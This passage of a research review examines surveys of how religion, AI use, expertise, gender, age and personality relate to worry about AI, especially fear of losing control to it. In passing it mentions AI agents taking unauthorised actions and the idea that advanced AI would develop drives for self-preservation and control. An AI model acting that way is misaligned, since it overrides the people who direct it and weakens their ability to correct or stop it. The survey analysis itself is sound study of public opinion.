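In the fifth study, an experiment, Jackson and colleagues randomly assigned 1,400 people to read about three advances in AI, such as ChatGPT, or three in other sciences, such as a discovery about how the brain produces sign language. Participants then rated how much each advance increased or decreased their religious conviction. Ratings were 0.71 points lower in the AI group (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 0.91). The difference was 1.05 points among religious participants and a statistically non-significant 0.19 points among non-religious participants.

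The experiment is good evidence that people react differently to AI than to other science, but weaker evidence that AI reduces faith. Part of the gap between the groups could exist because the scientific discoveries strengthened people's conviction. Participants also judged the effect on themselves just after reading, and people can be wrong about what changed their minds.

If admiration for AI leads some people to leave religion, the remaining believers will be more worried on average than non-believers, even if faith doesn't make anyone worry. Suppose a town has 500 religious and 500 non-religious people, and half of each group worry about AI. Then 25 of the 250 unworried believers lose their faith. Now 250 of the 475 remaining believers worry (53%), compared with 250 of the 525 non-believers (48%). A survey would find a 5-point gap, although nobody's level of worry had changed.

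Reverse causation could account for a weak correlation between religiosity and worry, but probably not for one of 0.20, as was found between spirituality and worry about superintelligence. For a correlation that strong, 100 of the 250 unworried believers would have to lose their faith. In the New Zealand study, only 17% of people changed their belief in God even once, in either direction and for any reason. Holding age or income constant would not reveal whether religiosity or worry came first, but following the same people over time could.

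### Why believers might worry more, or less

Many believers hold that God made only humans in his own image. An AI that talks and reasons might seem to threaten that status, which would explain dislike of the technology. But the same belief could reduce fear of takeover, since someone who thinks a machine can never have a will of its own may find it absurd that one would turn on humanity.

The evidence that religious people think only humans can have minds is weak. In Dreksler and colleagues' public sample, religious people did not expect AI with subjective experience to arrive significantly later than others did. These forecasts are a weak test, though, because one version of the question did not let people answer "never". Zheng and colleagues found that religious people were slightly more inclined to see chatbots as human-like, by 0.09 points for each point of religious practice after adjustment.

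A moral objection to creating minds fits some of the findings better. *God or the Machine?* tested aversion to "playing God", belief in creation in God's image, and moral progressivism as possible explanations, and concluded that moral attitudes to interfering with nature may shape the link between religiosity and dislike of AI. Religious Americans' support for banning sentient AI is consistent with this. But Grundke et al. found mixed results for monotheistic religiosity in their experiments with robots, where an objection to artificial minds should have shown up clearly. People can also hold this objection without fearing a loss of control, because they can think it wrong to build even a perfectly obedient mind.

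Trust in providence, the belief that God guides events, should make extinction seem less likely, while expecting the end times should make it seem more likely, at least to people who think humans will bring them about. These effects could cancel out in a survey. If a third of believers were 15 percentage points more likely than non-believers to fear AI takeover because they expected the end soon, another third were 15 points less likely because they trusted God to prevent it, and the rest were equally likely, believers as a whole would be no more or less likely than non-believers to fear it.

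A survey experiment could separate some of these explanations. Researchers would describe the same loss of control to everyone, but tell a random half that the AI was conscious and the other half that it was not. If religious people object mainly to artificial minds, religiosity should predict worry only when the AI is conscious. If they trust in providence, religiosity should predict less worry in both versions. With about 800 respondents, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a correlation of 0.20 in one half and zero in the other.

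## Does knowing about AI, or using it, make people more or less worried?

American adults who use AI tools are slightly less worried about AI than those who don't, but this may be because worried people avoid the tools. AI researchers expect far more good from AI than the public does, and in a 2023 comparison they rated AI takeover and similar disasters as less likely. But the researchers who have thought most about the effects of very advanced AI tend to think catastrophe is more likely than their colleagues do.

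Many AI researchers believe that the public worries about AI because it misunderstands the technology. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024), 55% of the 671 researchers asked said that people's concerns about future risks from AI come "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstandings of AI research.

One hypothesis is that people who know more about AI worry less. To test it, researchers have to separate self-rated knowledge, tested knowledge, everyday use and professional expertise, which people often lump together. For example, someone may talk to a chatbot every day without knowing how it works.

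### Self-rated and tested knowledge

Self-rated knowledge of AI did not clearly predict general concern about AI in Clearer Thinking's survey. Self-ratings are a poor measure of what people know, because they also reflect how confident people are.

For *Adopting AI* (2023), Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020, asking how much they supported autonomous vehicles, surgery, weapons and cyber defence. In 2020, they also scored each person's familiarity with AI from 0 to 5. People scored points for using AI at home or at work, for using algorithms that recommend films or music, and for correctly answering two questions about what counts as AI and machine learning.

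With demographic traits held constant, people with high familiarity were 9% more supportive of autonomous vehicles than people with low familiarity, 10% more supportive of autonomous surgery and 6% more supportive of autonomous cyber defence. The two groups did not clearly differ in their support for autonomous weapons.

When Horowitz and colleagues analysed each part of the score separately, correct answers did not predict support for any of the four technologies. The link between the score and support came mainly from people's use of AI. They suggest that the test may have been too difficult to distinguish well-informed people from everyone else. Only 46 of the 1,000 people scored near the top of the scale, with a 4 or 5.

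These surveys are now mostly of historical interest. Horowitz and colleagues ran them before ChatGPT existed, and their main results are about support for particular uses of AI, not worry.

Palm and colleagues cite German studies by Said and colleagues in which people who knew more about AI saw lower risks and greater benefits. But the review by Dreksler, Law and colleagues found that knowledge did not reliably predict attitudes to AI.

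Knowing more about AI could raise or lower fear of losing control to it. Someone who learns that a chatbot works by predicting text may stop imagining a scheming robot, while someone who learns how little developers understand about their systems' decisions may worry more. In Grace and colleagues' survey, only 20% of 912 researchers thought it more likely than not that users of typical advanced AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for the systems' choices.

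### Everyday use

Palm and colleagues' May 2024 US survey gives a clearer picture of how using AI relates to worry. Respondents rated their worry from 1 to 7 about eight possible harms, including faked election material, scams, job losses and over-policing. The item closest to loss of control was about robots becoming conscious, but a conscious robot could still obey people. The average of the eight ratings therefore measures general concern about AI.

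On scales from 1 to 7, people who used AI writing tools such as ChatGPT scored 0.26 points lower on concern and 0.86 points higher on support for developing AI further. Palm and colleagues adjusted these associations for gender, race, education, income, party, religiosity, trust in science, and beliefs about how cautious scientists and companies should be.

The coefficients probably compare users with non-users. Palm and colleagues asked how often people used the tools, on a five-point scale from "never" to "daily". If 0.86 were the difference for each step, daily users would score 3.4 points higher on support than non-users, which is more than half the length of the support scale.

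Using AI is more closely linked to support for its development than to worry about it. Palm and colleagues' fit statistics imply that concern and support each have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points among people with the same measured traits. Users are therefore about 0.2 standard deviations less concerned than similar non-users, but more than 0.6 standard deviations more supportive. Many users evidently share most of the public's worries but still want companies to continue developing AI.

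Freelance writers show a similar pattern. In *Voices of Freelance Professional Writers on AI* (2025), writers who used AI had more positive views of its progress than writers who did not, but felt just as threatened by it, though the threat was to their work rather than to human control. Writers may also have unusual reasons for using AI, since a freelancer who fears losing clients to it may feel she has to use it to keep up.

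### Does use reduce worry, or does worry reduce use?

Using AI could reassure people. A nervous person who tries a chatbot may find it helpful, or find that it makes so many mistakes that a takeover seems absurd. But people who fear AI may also avoid using it, which researchers call self-selection. This can make users less worried on average than non-users even if using AI never changes anyone's mind.

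A mild reluctance among worried people to use AI tools could account for the whole gap that Palm and colleagues found. Suppose half of adults use AI tools, including 55% of people one standard deviation less worried than average and 45% of people one standard deviation more worried. Users would then be 0.2 standard deviations less worried than non-users. The same reluctance could also help explain why heavy users of AI apps in Australia were less worried.

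People who stop using AI can add to the gap, because someone who tries a chatbot, dislikes what it does and gives up will count as a non-user in a later survey. Palm and colleagues' question made this more likely, because the lowest frequency it offered above "never" was once a week. Someone who had used ChatGPT twice and stopped had no accurate answer, and may have ticked "never".

Age could also explain part of the link. Palm and colleagues recorded age but did not include it in the regression they report. They cite a survey in which men aged 18 to 44 were the most likely to use language models regularly. If older people worry more and use AI less, users will be less worried than non-users partly because they are younger.

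Horowitz and colleagues similarly found that people who more often handed over control of a car, by using ride-sharing apps such as Uber, were more likely to be unconcerned about the safety of autonomous vehicles. In their 2020 sample, 15% of the 564 people who had never used such an app before the pandemic were unconcerned, compared with 24% of those who had used one a few times a year and almost 40% of the 46 who had used one at least a few times a week.

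Horowitz and colleagues' explanation is that people who already let someone else drive find it easier to let a machine drive. But people who are relaxed about giving up control may be more willing both to ride with other drivers and to trust autonomous vehicles. People without a driving licence offer a rough test, since many of them depend on other drivers whether or not they like giving up control. They were slightly more supportive of autonomous vehicles than licence holders (2.52 compared with 2.37, on a scale from 1 to 4), but the difference was not statistically significant. Only 123 people had no licence, too few to show which explanation is right.

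These results should not be applied to people who now use AI agents heavily. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes learns little about whether people can control AI, while someone who leaves an agent to work alone for hours can see whether it follows its instructions. One unauthorised action might worry that person more than many good answers would reassure them. Frequent use of agents could therefore raise fear of losing control even while it lowers concern about AI in general.

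### AI researchers compared with the public

AI researchers and the public differ more about the benefits of AI than about its harms. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) compares answers from 4,260 researchers who had published AI papers, surveyed in June and July 2024, with a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics.

9% of the researchers thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public. Fewer than 1% of the researchers and 36% of the public thought AI could not improve people's lives. But both groups chose the same three harms most often: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime.

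The researchers worked in 92 countries, so differences between countries could explain some of the gap. But O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial difference between researchers in Britain and those elsewhere.

A survey by Bao and colleagues, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, shows the same contrast more clearly. It sorted 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public by how much risk and benefit they saw in AI.

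| View of AI | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The sceptical group's name suggests that it saw high risks and low benefits. If so, scientists were about as likely as the public to see high risks (50% versus 47%), though they were more hopeful. Pew Research Center also compared the public with 1,013 AI experts and found that the experts were more optimistic, but both groups wanted more regulation.

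All of these comparisons are about AI in general. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) provide the best comparison for loss of control in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*. In October 2023, they asked about 400 registered US voters and 120 AI experts to rate how likely 18 possible disasters were within a decade or two, and how much damage each would do. The experts had all published at one of the three leading machine learning conferences.

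Three of the disasters were existential. The first was AI takeover, in which AI overtakes the world's governments and imposes a form of rule that most people reject. The second was the collapse of civilisation, for instance because people lose control of an automated food supply. The third was human extinction, with no stated cause.

Voters rated the existential disasters as more likely than experts did (β = 0.656), and did the same for misuse, such as terrorist attacks with AI weapons (β = 0.319). Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not state the units of β, but the type of regression they describe normally uses log-odds. If β is in log-odds, voters would give about a 18% chance to an existential disaster to which experts gave 10%. Both groups considered existential disasters less likely than other kinds, but more damaging.

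The experts who took part may not be typical of their field. Gruetzemacher and colleagues emailed 8,000 experts and offered $50 for ten minutes' work, but only 1.5% took part. Men made up 84% of those who finished, compared with about half of the voters. If women worry a quarter of a standard deviation more than men, as in Clearer Thinking's survey, the difference in gender mix would produce a gap of only about 0.09 standard deviations between experts and voters, so gender probably explains a small part of the result.

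The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) found that worry does not fall steadily with familiarity. It compared the AI researchers it surveyed with the 2,068 registered voters in a 2023 Harvard CAPS/Harris poll. The third of voters who had tried AI were less concerned than the rest, but the researchers were about as concerned as the voters who had never tried it.

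The comparison is rough because the two surveys worded their questions differently and the comparison mostly concerned harms such as misinformation and unemployment. Still, it is a reason to doubt that using a chatbot affects worry in the same way as knowing how one works.

### How much AI researchers disagree

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They asked some of the researchers how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high estimates, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

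A separate random group estimated the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause the same outcomes. The median estimate was 10% and the mean was 19.4%. The two groups' answers are inconsistent, because a disaster caused by loss of control is one kind of AI disaster and so cannot be more likely than AI disasters as a whole.

The 3.2-point difference between the means is unlikely to be due to chance, since the margin of error is about 2.3 points and the medians differed in the same way in 2022. Naming a cause probably makes the disaster easier to imagine. Experts' estimates of loss of control therefore depend on wording, much as the public's do.

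O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" rather than asking for probabilities. Existential risk came up in 3.4% of answers, alignment and control (making AI follow human values and stay under human direction) in 4.0%, and human disempowerment in 1.0%. One answer could count in several categories, so at most 8.4% of answers mentioned any of these three. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

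O'Donovan and colleagues found that few researchers put existential risk first, and they conclude that public debate gives it too much prominence. But a researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction may still put misinformation first, since it is already happening. In Grace and colleagues' survey, 86% of researchers said that false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern. So the two surveys don't conflict. Researchers, like the Americans in Quinnipiac's poll, tend to put misuse ahead of loss of control.

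Both surveys are more than two years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions a 2024 survey but gives no results. Earlier results suggest that faster progress does not necessarily raise researchers' estimates of the risk of catastrophe. Between 2022 and 2023, their forecast for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047, but their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment stayed at 5%.

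Critics also question who answers such surveys. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in one because many questions assumed an "existential-risk perspective", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many sceptics did the same, the published estimates would be too high.

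Grace and colleagues received answers from 15% of the researchers they reached, and 38% of those respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. That share would be about right for all the researchers reached if nonrespondents held similar views, but it would be about 6% if every nonrespondent put the chance below 10%.

The true figure is probably much closer to 38%. Grace and colleagues offered payment and kept the invitation vague, so most people who ignored it did not know the survey would ask about extinction. More than 90% of the people who saw each question answered it, which suggests that few reacted as Dietterich did. Only 10.3% said they had thought extensively about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, so committed campaigners cannot have dominated the sample.

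### Which researchers expect catastrophe

The median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 9% among researchers who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the issue, and 5% among those who had thought little about it. The median was the same for researchers in universities and in industry. It was 10% for those who took their first degree in Asia and 5% for those who took it in North America or Europe.

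The effect of thinking about the issue is less clear in answers to another question, which asked how good or bad the long-run results of such machines would be. The median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 5%, whether people had thought more or less about the issue. Those who had thought more gave a higher probability to an extremely good outcome (15%, compared with 10%). Perhaps thinking about advanced AI makes people take extreme possibilities more seriously, whether good or bad.

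Specialists in different fields also give different answers. In a 2022 forecasting tournament cited in the journal version of Grace and colleagues' paper, Karger and colleagues asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 4.75% among general experts on existential risk, 3% among AI experts, and 2% among experts on nuclear and biological risks. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, gave 0.38%.

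The superforecasters clearly differed from the AI experts, but the three expert groups did not clearly differ from one another. The existential risk group, for example, had only 15 experts, and the 95% confidence interval for their median ran from 1.9% to 14%. People who fear extinction may also be more likely to make a career of studying it.

Some of the disagreement is about how capable AI will become. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 51% of researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking, was inevitable, while 24% disagreed. About 5% of those who agreed named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Researchers who did not think AGI was inevitable were more likely to worry about hype (10% versus 2%).

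This makes sense because someone who thinks AI will never reach human-level abilities has little reason to fear that it will take over. But 95% of the researchers who thought AGI was inevitable still named something else as their main worry, so expecting very capable AI is rarely enough to make loss of control a researcher's top concern.

### Do sceptics simply not know the arguments?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, argues that some experts may be sceptical because they have never studied AI safety. He surveyed 111 experts on how well they knew several AI safety concepts. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% said they knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name.

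Experts who knew the concept better were less likely to agree that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI (r = −0.23). Familiarity therefore accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. The gap was larger for scalable oversight, or methods of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among experts familiar with it, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others.

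A handful of safety researchers could account for much of this. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from an AI safety fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey. Field's published averages for the group are all multiples of one-seventh, so it probably had only seven members. Being a safety researcher predicted disagreeing that people overstate the risks (r of about −0.4) better than knowing about instrumental convergence did.

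The seven gave an average answer of 1.29 on a scale from 1 to 5, so none of them can have agreed that we can always turn AI off. If all seven knew about scalable oversight, leaving them out would raise agreement among those who knew about it from 15% to about 21%. The gap would then be 20 points, with a margin of error of about 21 points. Knowledge might still matter among the other experts, but the sample is too small to show it.

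Experts can also accept an argument without knowing its name. In Field's survey, 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to the idea of instrumental convergence. Many of those who agreed must have been unfamiliar with that term, so testing whether sceptics know the vocabulary is an imperfect way to measure whether they have considered the arguments.

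The main alternative explanation is that people who are already worried seek out the arguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) offers some evidence for this. Before the Harvard University event it describes, the audience gave an average probability of 50.5% for extinction or severe disempowerment, about three times the 16.2% among AI researchers in 2023. The surveys differed slightly in question and answer format and were more than two years apart, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

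Most of the worry among people who knew the arguments came before they learned them. Someone who surveyed the same audience a week later would have found these people far more worried than everyone else, and could easily have concluded that the arguments were the reason. Grace and colleagues make the same point about researchers, some of whom may have thought a lot about advanced AI because it already concerned them.

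Field ran an experiment to try to distinguish between the two explanations. He randomly assigned experts to read one of four short texts and asked for their views before and after. Three of the texts were warnings, written by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote *Situational Awareness*, and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy. The fourth was a WIRED article on preventing misuse, which did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but Field found no clear effect of any text.

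This is only weak evidence against the idea that sceptics would change their minds as soon as they heard the arguments. About 87 experts got that far, or 22 for each text. Even if their answers before and after reading were closely related (a correlation of 0.8), an effect would have had to be about half a standard deviation or larger for the experiment to have at least an 80% chance of detecting it. Reading a few pages also gives people much less exposure to the arguments than months of study.

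Field's data could test more directly whether sceptics simply don't know the arguments. If that were so, the warnings should have changed the views of experts who had never heard of instrumental convergence more than those of experts who knew it well. Field does not report that comparison, and with so few readers, only a very large difference would have been detectable.

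## Do gender, age, parenthood and personality make a difference?

Women worry somewhat more about AI in general than men do, but the gap seems to be smaller for fear that AI will escape human control. Findings about age are inconsistent, and researchers have rarely compared parents with other adults. In one American study, personality traits predicted attitudes to AI much better than age and gender did, but all three together explained only 14% of the variation. Among the personality traits tested against fear of autonomous AI, difficulty coping with uncertainty has the clearest link, though it is weak.

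### How large is the gender gap?

In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked more than 5,800 US adults what effect they expected AI to have over the next 20 years. According to *Women are more negative about the future of AI than men*, 43% of women and 36% of men expected a negative effect on society. The gap was wider for a positive effect, which 22% of men and 11% of women expected.

The gender gap can be wider for a specific worry. UMBC Institute of Politics' *Gender Differences in Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that women in Maryland were more concerned than men about nearly every issue in its poll. Sixty-seven percent of women were "very" concerned about AI and automation replacing jobs, compared with 50% of men.

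Neither poll measures concern about loss of control separately. *Women Worry, Men Adopt* (Stephany and Duszynski, 2026) comes closer, using a British government survey of 9,172 adults from 2023 and 2024. Women made up 57% of respondents who named mental health as a concern about AI, but only 50.5% of those who named the loss of human agency (people's ability to make their own choices). Since about half of adults are women, women were hardly more likely than men to name loss of agency.

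Two psychological surveys measured fear of AI that acts by itself. Uğur and Dursun asked about "cybernetic revolt", for example whether AI may one day act against human control. Women scored slightly higher than men, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Kerbage, Akkari and colleagues (2026), in *From Locus of Control to Fear*, asked 1,849 young adults in Lebanon, Saudi Arabia, Morocco and Palestine how much they feared things like robots that make their own decisions. Women were again slightly more afraid.

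The table puts these gaps on one scale. For percentages, the conversion assumes that worry follows a bell curve among both women and men.

| Measure | Survey | Women | Men | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Very" concerned about AI replacing jobs | Maryland adults, 2025 | 67% | 50% | 0.44 |
| Expects AI's impact on society to be negative | US adults, February 2026 | 43% | 36% | 0.18 |
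| Fear of autonomous robots and AI (average score) | Young adults in four Arab countries, July 2023 | 5.25 | 4.81 | 0.15 |
| Fear of "cybernetic revolt" (average, 1 to 5) | Adults surveyed by a Turkish university, 2024 | 3.10 | 2.95 | 0.12 |

The gender gap averages 0.13 standard deviations across the two surveys on autonomous AI, about half the 0.27 gap in Clearer Thinking's average of sixteen concerns. Chance could explain the difference between these gaps, because Clearer Thinking's margin of error was about 0.2. Both surveys on autonomous AI also relied on volunteers, who may not be typical of women and men in their countries.

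### Why women might worry more

Women may simply be more cautious about risk of any kind. Beatrice Magistro, Sophie Borwein and colleagues tested this in November 2023 by asking about 3,000 people in the United States and Canada to rate, from 1 to 10, whether the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits. The Indian news outlet NDTV gives the averages as 4.87 for women and 4.38 for men. Both are below the midpoint of 5.5, so even the average woman leaned slightly towards thinking the benefits were greater. Euronews (2026) says women are about 11 percent more likely than men to say that the risks outweigh the benefits, but it was women's average rating that was 11 percent higher, not the share of women who agreed.

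The researchers also offered respondents a choice between a guaranteed $1,000 and an even chance of $2,000 or nothing. Women chose the guaranteed money more often, a sign of risk aversion because the two options are worth the same on average. In an experiment, the researchers varied the stated likelihood that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed. As that likelihood fell, women's support for companies adopting AI fell more sharply than men's. When job gains were certain, the gender gap in support disappeared.

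This is good evidence that women react more strongly to uncertainty about AI and jobs, although it does not show why. The reaction also does not seem specific to AI. According to ScienceBlog, the gender gap in the survey was about as large as the one on trade policy. Castelo and Ward had already found that men saw less risk than women in medical AI, driverless cars and AI in general, even among people with similar politics and demographic traits. *RF‐EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities*, a survey of 2,169 people in Germany and Greece, found much the same gap for an older technology. Women's emotional sense of risk from the radio-frequency fields that mobile phones and masts emit was 0.24 standard deviations higher than men's.

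Women's lower use of AI explains very little of the gap in concern. The Persistent's *The AI Gender Gap Is Narrowing* reports that two years before Pew Research Center's February 2026 survey, men were 11 percentage points more likely than women to use chatbots, but that women have since largely caught up. Pew found that 44% of each sex had used ChatGPT. Women's outlook was still more negative. Palm and colleagues found that AI users were about 0.2 standard deviations less concerned than similar non-users. Even if using AI caused all of that difference, an 11-point gap in use would make women only about 0.02 standard deviations more concerned than men (0.11 × 0.2).

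Park (2026) reports in *The Gender Gap in AI* that men still use chatbots more often than women. But worry may be a cause of women's lower use rather than a result of it. In Stephany and Duszynski's British data, 20.9% of men and 15.5% of women used generative AI at least weekly for personal purposes, and the gap was especially wide among people concerned about AI's effects on society. The survey's two waves sampled different people, so the data cannot show whether worry came before low use.

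Northeastern Global News (2026) reports that Magistro and colleagues also attributed the gap partly to women's greater exposure to harms such as job displacement and bias. Women hold many of the clerical jobs that AI could change most. But exposure is probably only part of the answer. Stephany and Duszynski cite research by Enock and colleagues in which women were more afraid of online harms than men, despite similar exposure. If exposure does matter, it could help explain why the gap looks smaller for loss of control, since an AI takeover would threaten everyone whatever their job.

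Lower trust in institutions is the explanation for the gender gap with the least support. In the study of radio-frequency fields, Greek women trusted the radiation protection authorities less than Greek men did, but the researchers found no such difference in Germany. German women still saw more risk than German men, so women can worry more without trusting less. The gap in perceived risk was wider in Greece, so lower trust may have contributed there. Trust in radiation authorities may also differ from trust in AI companies, so a direct test would hold trust in AI companies constant.

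### Age

Young adults now seem to have the most negative view of AI. In an NBC News poll from March 2026, which The Greek Courier (2026) republished, AI's net rating (the share with a positive view minus the share with a negative one) was −44 among voters aged 18 to 34, −41 among women aged 18 to 49, and +2 among men over 50.

Some earlier studies found that older people were more negative about AI. *AI as a boss* (Mays, Lei and colleagues, 2021) found that older Americans were less comfortable with AI in various roles, and *Attitudes towards AI* (Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues, 2024) found that they had less favourable attitudes towards it (β = −0.17).

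Opinion may have changed since then, but the earlier studies also used different measures, partly asking whether people would feel comfortable with AI or want to use it. Older people can be reluctant to use a new technology without expecting it to harm society, and younger people can use it every day but dislike its effects on them. According to TechSpot's *Pew survey*, 61% of young adults in a 2025 Pew study said AI could harm people's ability to think creatively.

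In YouGov's April 2023 poll, young adults were already more concerned than older adults that AI would end humanity, which supports the idea that age differences depend on which concern is measured. The poll is also the best evidence on age and extreme outcomes, though it does not isolate concern about loss of control.

Polls about jobs also differ on whether age matters. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, and that Generation Z, the youngest adults, were the most pessimistic. In June, Pew found that 71% expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years, and TechSpot reports that age no longer made a difference. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because a 20-year horizon may encourage older people to think about their grandchildren's prospects rather than today's job market.

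Uğur and Dursun compared five age groups, from 18–24 to 55 and over, on nine scales and found no significant differences after correction. Kerbage and colleagues found almost no correlation between age and fear of autonomous AI (r = 0.01), but most of their participants were close to the average age of 21, so their study can't be used to compare young and old adults.

### Education, income and parenthood

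People with more money and education tend to view AI more favourably. In the April 2026 Fox News poll, 54% of voters with household incomes of at least $100,000 had a favourable view of AI, and 60% of women without a college degree had an unfavourable one. A study of Greek nurses, *Exploring Nurses’ Perspectives on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, found that nurses who were worse off financially were more afraid of AI, after adjustment for other traits.

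Clearer Thinking, by contrast, found no clear link between average concern and either education or income after controlling for other traits. Those controls may explain part of the disagreement. The Future of Life Institute found that graduates, people with high incomes and younger people, particularly young men, were more likely to say they had a working knowledge of AI. An unadjusted gap between rich and poor may therefore partly reflect gender, age or familiarity with AI. The studies also measured different outcomes, and someone can have a favourable view of AI and still be concerned about scams or takeover.

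It is reasonable to expect parents to worry more about loss of control, since someone with a young child may care more about what the world will be like in sixty years. However, the available figures mostly measure other things. The research institute Brookings reports an Axios and Morning Consult poll in which 53% of women and 26% of men said they would not let their children use AI products. This shows a gender gap in opinions about children's use of AI, but it does not compare parents with people who have no children. Australian parents rated some AI-enabled crimes as more likely than other adults did, but those crimes are forms of misuse, not loss of control.

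Uğur and Dursun could compare parents with people without children using data they already have. Their sample included 757 parents and 394 people without children, and they measured fear of AI acting against human control. They report whether people who eat healthily differ from those who do not, but give no such result for parents. With these group sizes, the margin of error would be about 0.12 standard deviations, small enough to detect a gap as large as the one Clearer Thinking found between women and men. They would need to adjust for age, because parents are older on average than adults without children.

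### The Big Five and conspiracy mentality

Psychologists often describe personality using five broad traits, called the Big Five. Openness to experience is curiosity and imagination, conscientiousness is diligence and self-discipline, and extraversion is being outgoing and talkative. Agreeableness is warmth and cooperativeness, and neuroticism is a tendency towards anxiety and vulnerability to stress.

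Stein and colleagues examined how these traits relate to attitudes to AI. They first built a questionnaire, the ATTARI-12, with twelve statements about people's thoughts, feelings and intended behaviour towards AI. Half the statements are positive and half negative, so someone who agrees with everything scores in the middle. In a sample of 490 Americans, the answers were highly consistent (a reliability of 0.93 out of 1). General attitudes to AI were also fairly stable among 150 German students who completed the questionnaire twice, about a month apart, as their two scores correlated at 0.80.

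The researchers then gave the ATTARI-12 and several personality tests to 298 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk. In a regression that added the predictors in steps, age and gender explained 2% of the variation in attitudes, and the Big Five added 8 percentage points. Three "dark" traits, including narcissism, added less than one point. Conspiracy mentality, a general tendency to suspect that powerful people are secretly controlling events, added 4 points. Together, the predictors explained 14%, or about 11% after the usual correction for the number of predictors.

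Agreeable people had more favourable attitudes to AI (β = 0.27), and people with a stronger conspiracy mentality had less favourable ones (β = −0.22). Stein and colleagues suggest that trust could explain both links. Agreeable people tend to trust others and may also trust the companies that build AI, whereas people who suspect hidden plots will probably distrust those companies. The AI conspiracy theories the study mentions involve powerful people using AI for surveillance or to replace others. Such suspicion is mostly fear of misuse, and people who have it need not fear that humans will lose control of AI.

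None of the other four Big Five traits was a significant predictor. Neuroticism had almost no correlation with attitudes to AI in Stein and colleagues' sample (r = −0.07), though with a margin of error of about 0.11, a weak link remains possible. The ATTARI-12 measures hope and willingness to use AI as well as worry, so an anxious person who finds AI useful may score near the average. Anxious people might well dislike an unpredictable technology, and in the June 2023 survey of 402 Americans, neurotic people did have less favourable views of AI's large-scale impact.

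The study found no significant gender difference, but it included only 102 women. Its margin of error for a gender gap was about 0.24 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a gap of the usual size.

### Locus of control and intolerance of uncertainty

Locus of control is the extent to which people believe that what happens to them is determined by their own efforts (an internal locus) or by fate, chance or other people (an external locus). Someone who already feels powerless might find it easier to imagine humanity losing control of AI.

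Mays and colleagues studied locus of control in a representative sample of 2,254 Americans. They found that comfort with AI has two separate dimensions, comfort with AI as a peer and comfort with AI as a superior. Locus of control was strongly associated with both, as were fear of robots, anxiety about communicating, and confidence in one's technical competence. Accepting AI as a superior is related to loss of control because it means letting a machine make decisions about people. But someone could accept an AI boss because she believes its owners can switch it off.

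Kerbage and colleagues measured fear more directly and also measured intolerance of uncertainty, which is difficulty coping with unclear or unpredictable situations. Its two parts are prospective anxiety, a preoccupation with future events and how to prepare for them, and inhibitory anxiety, a tendency to freeze when things are unclear. Fear of autonomous AI had a correlation of 0.24 with prospective anxiety and 0.20 with inhibitory anxiety, so they individually accounted for about 6% and 4% of the variation in fear. The correlation was 0.11 for an external locus of control and 0.04 for an internal one.

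The researchers then used mediation analysis to test whether locus of control is linked to fear through these anxieties. The method estimates how much anxiety changes with locus of control (*a*), and how much fear changes with anxiety when locus of control stays the same (*b*). The indirect effect is *a* × *b*, and any remaining link between locus of control and fear is the direct effect.

Three of the four indirect effects were statistically significant. People with a more internal locus of control had more prospective anxiety, which went with more fear (an indirect effect of 0.05). They also had less inhibitory anxiety, which went with less fear (−0.01). People with a more external locus of control had more inhibitory anxiety, which went with more fear (0.02). Neither internal nor external locus of control had a significant direct effect on fear.

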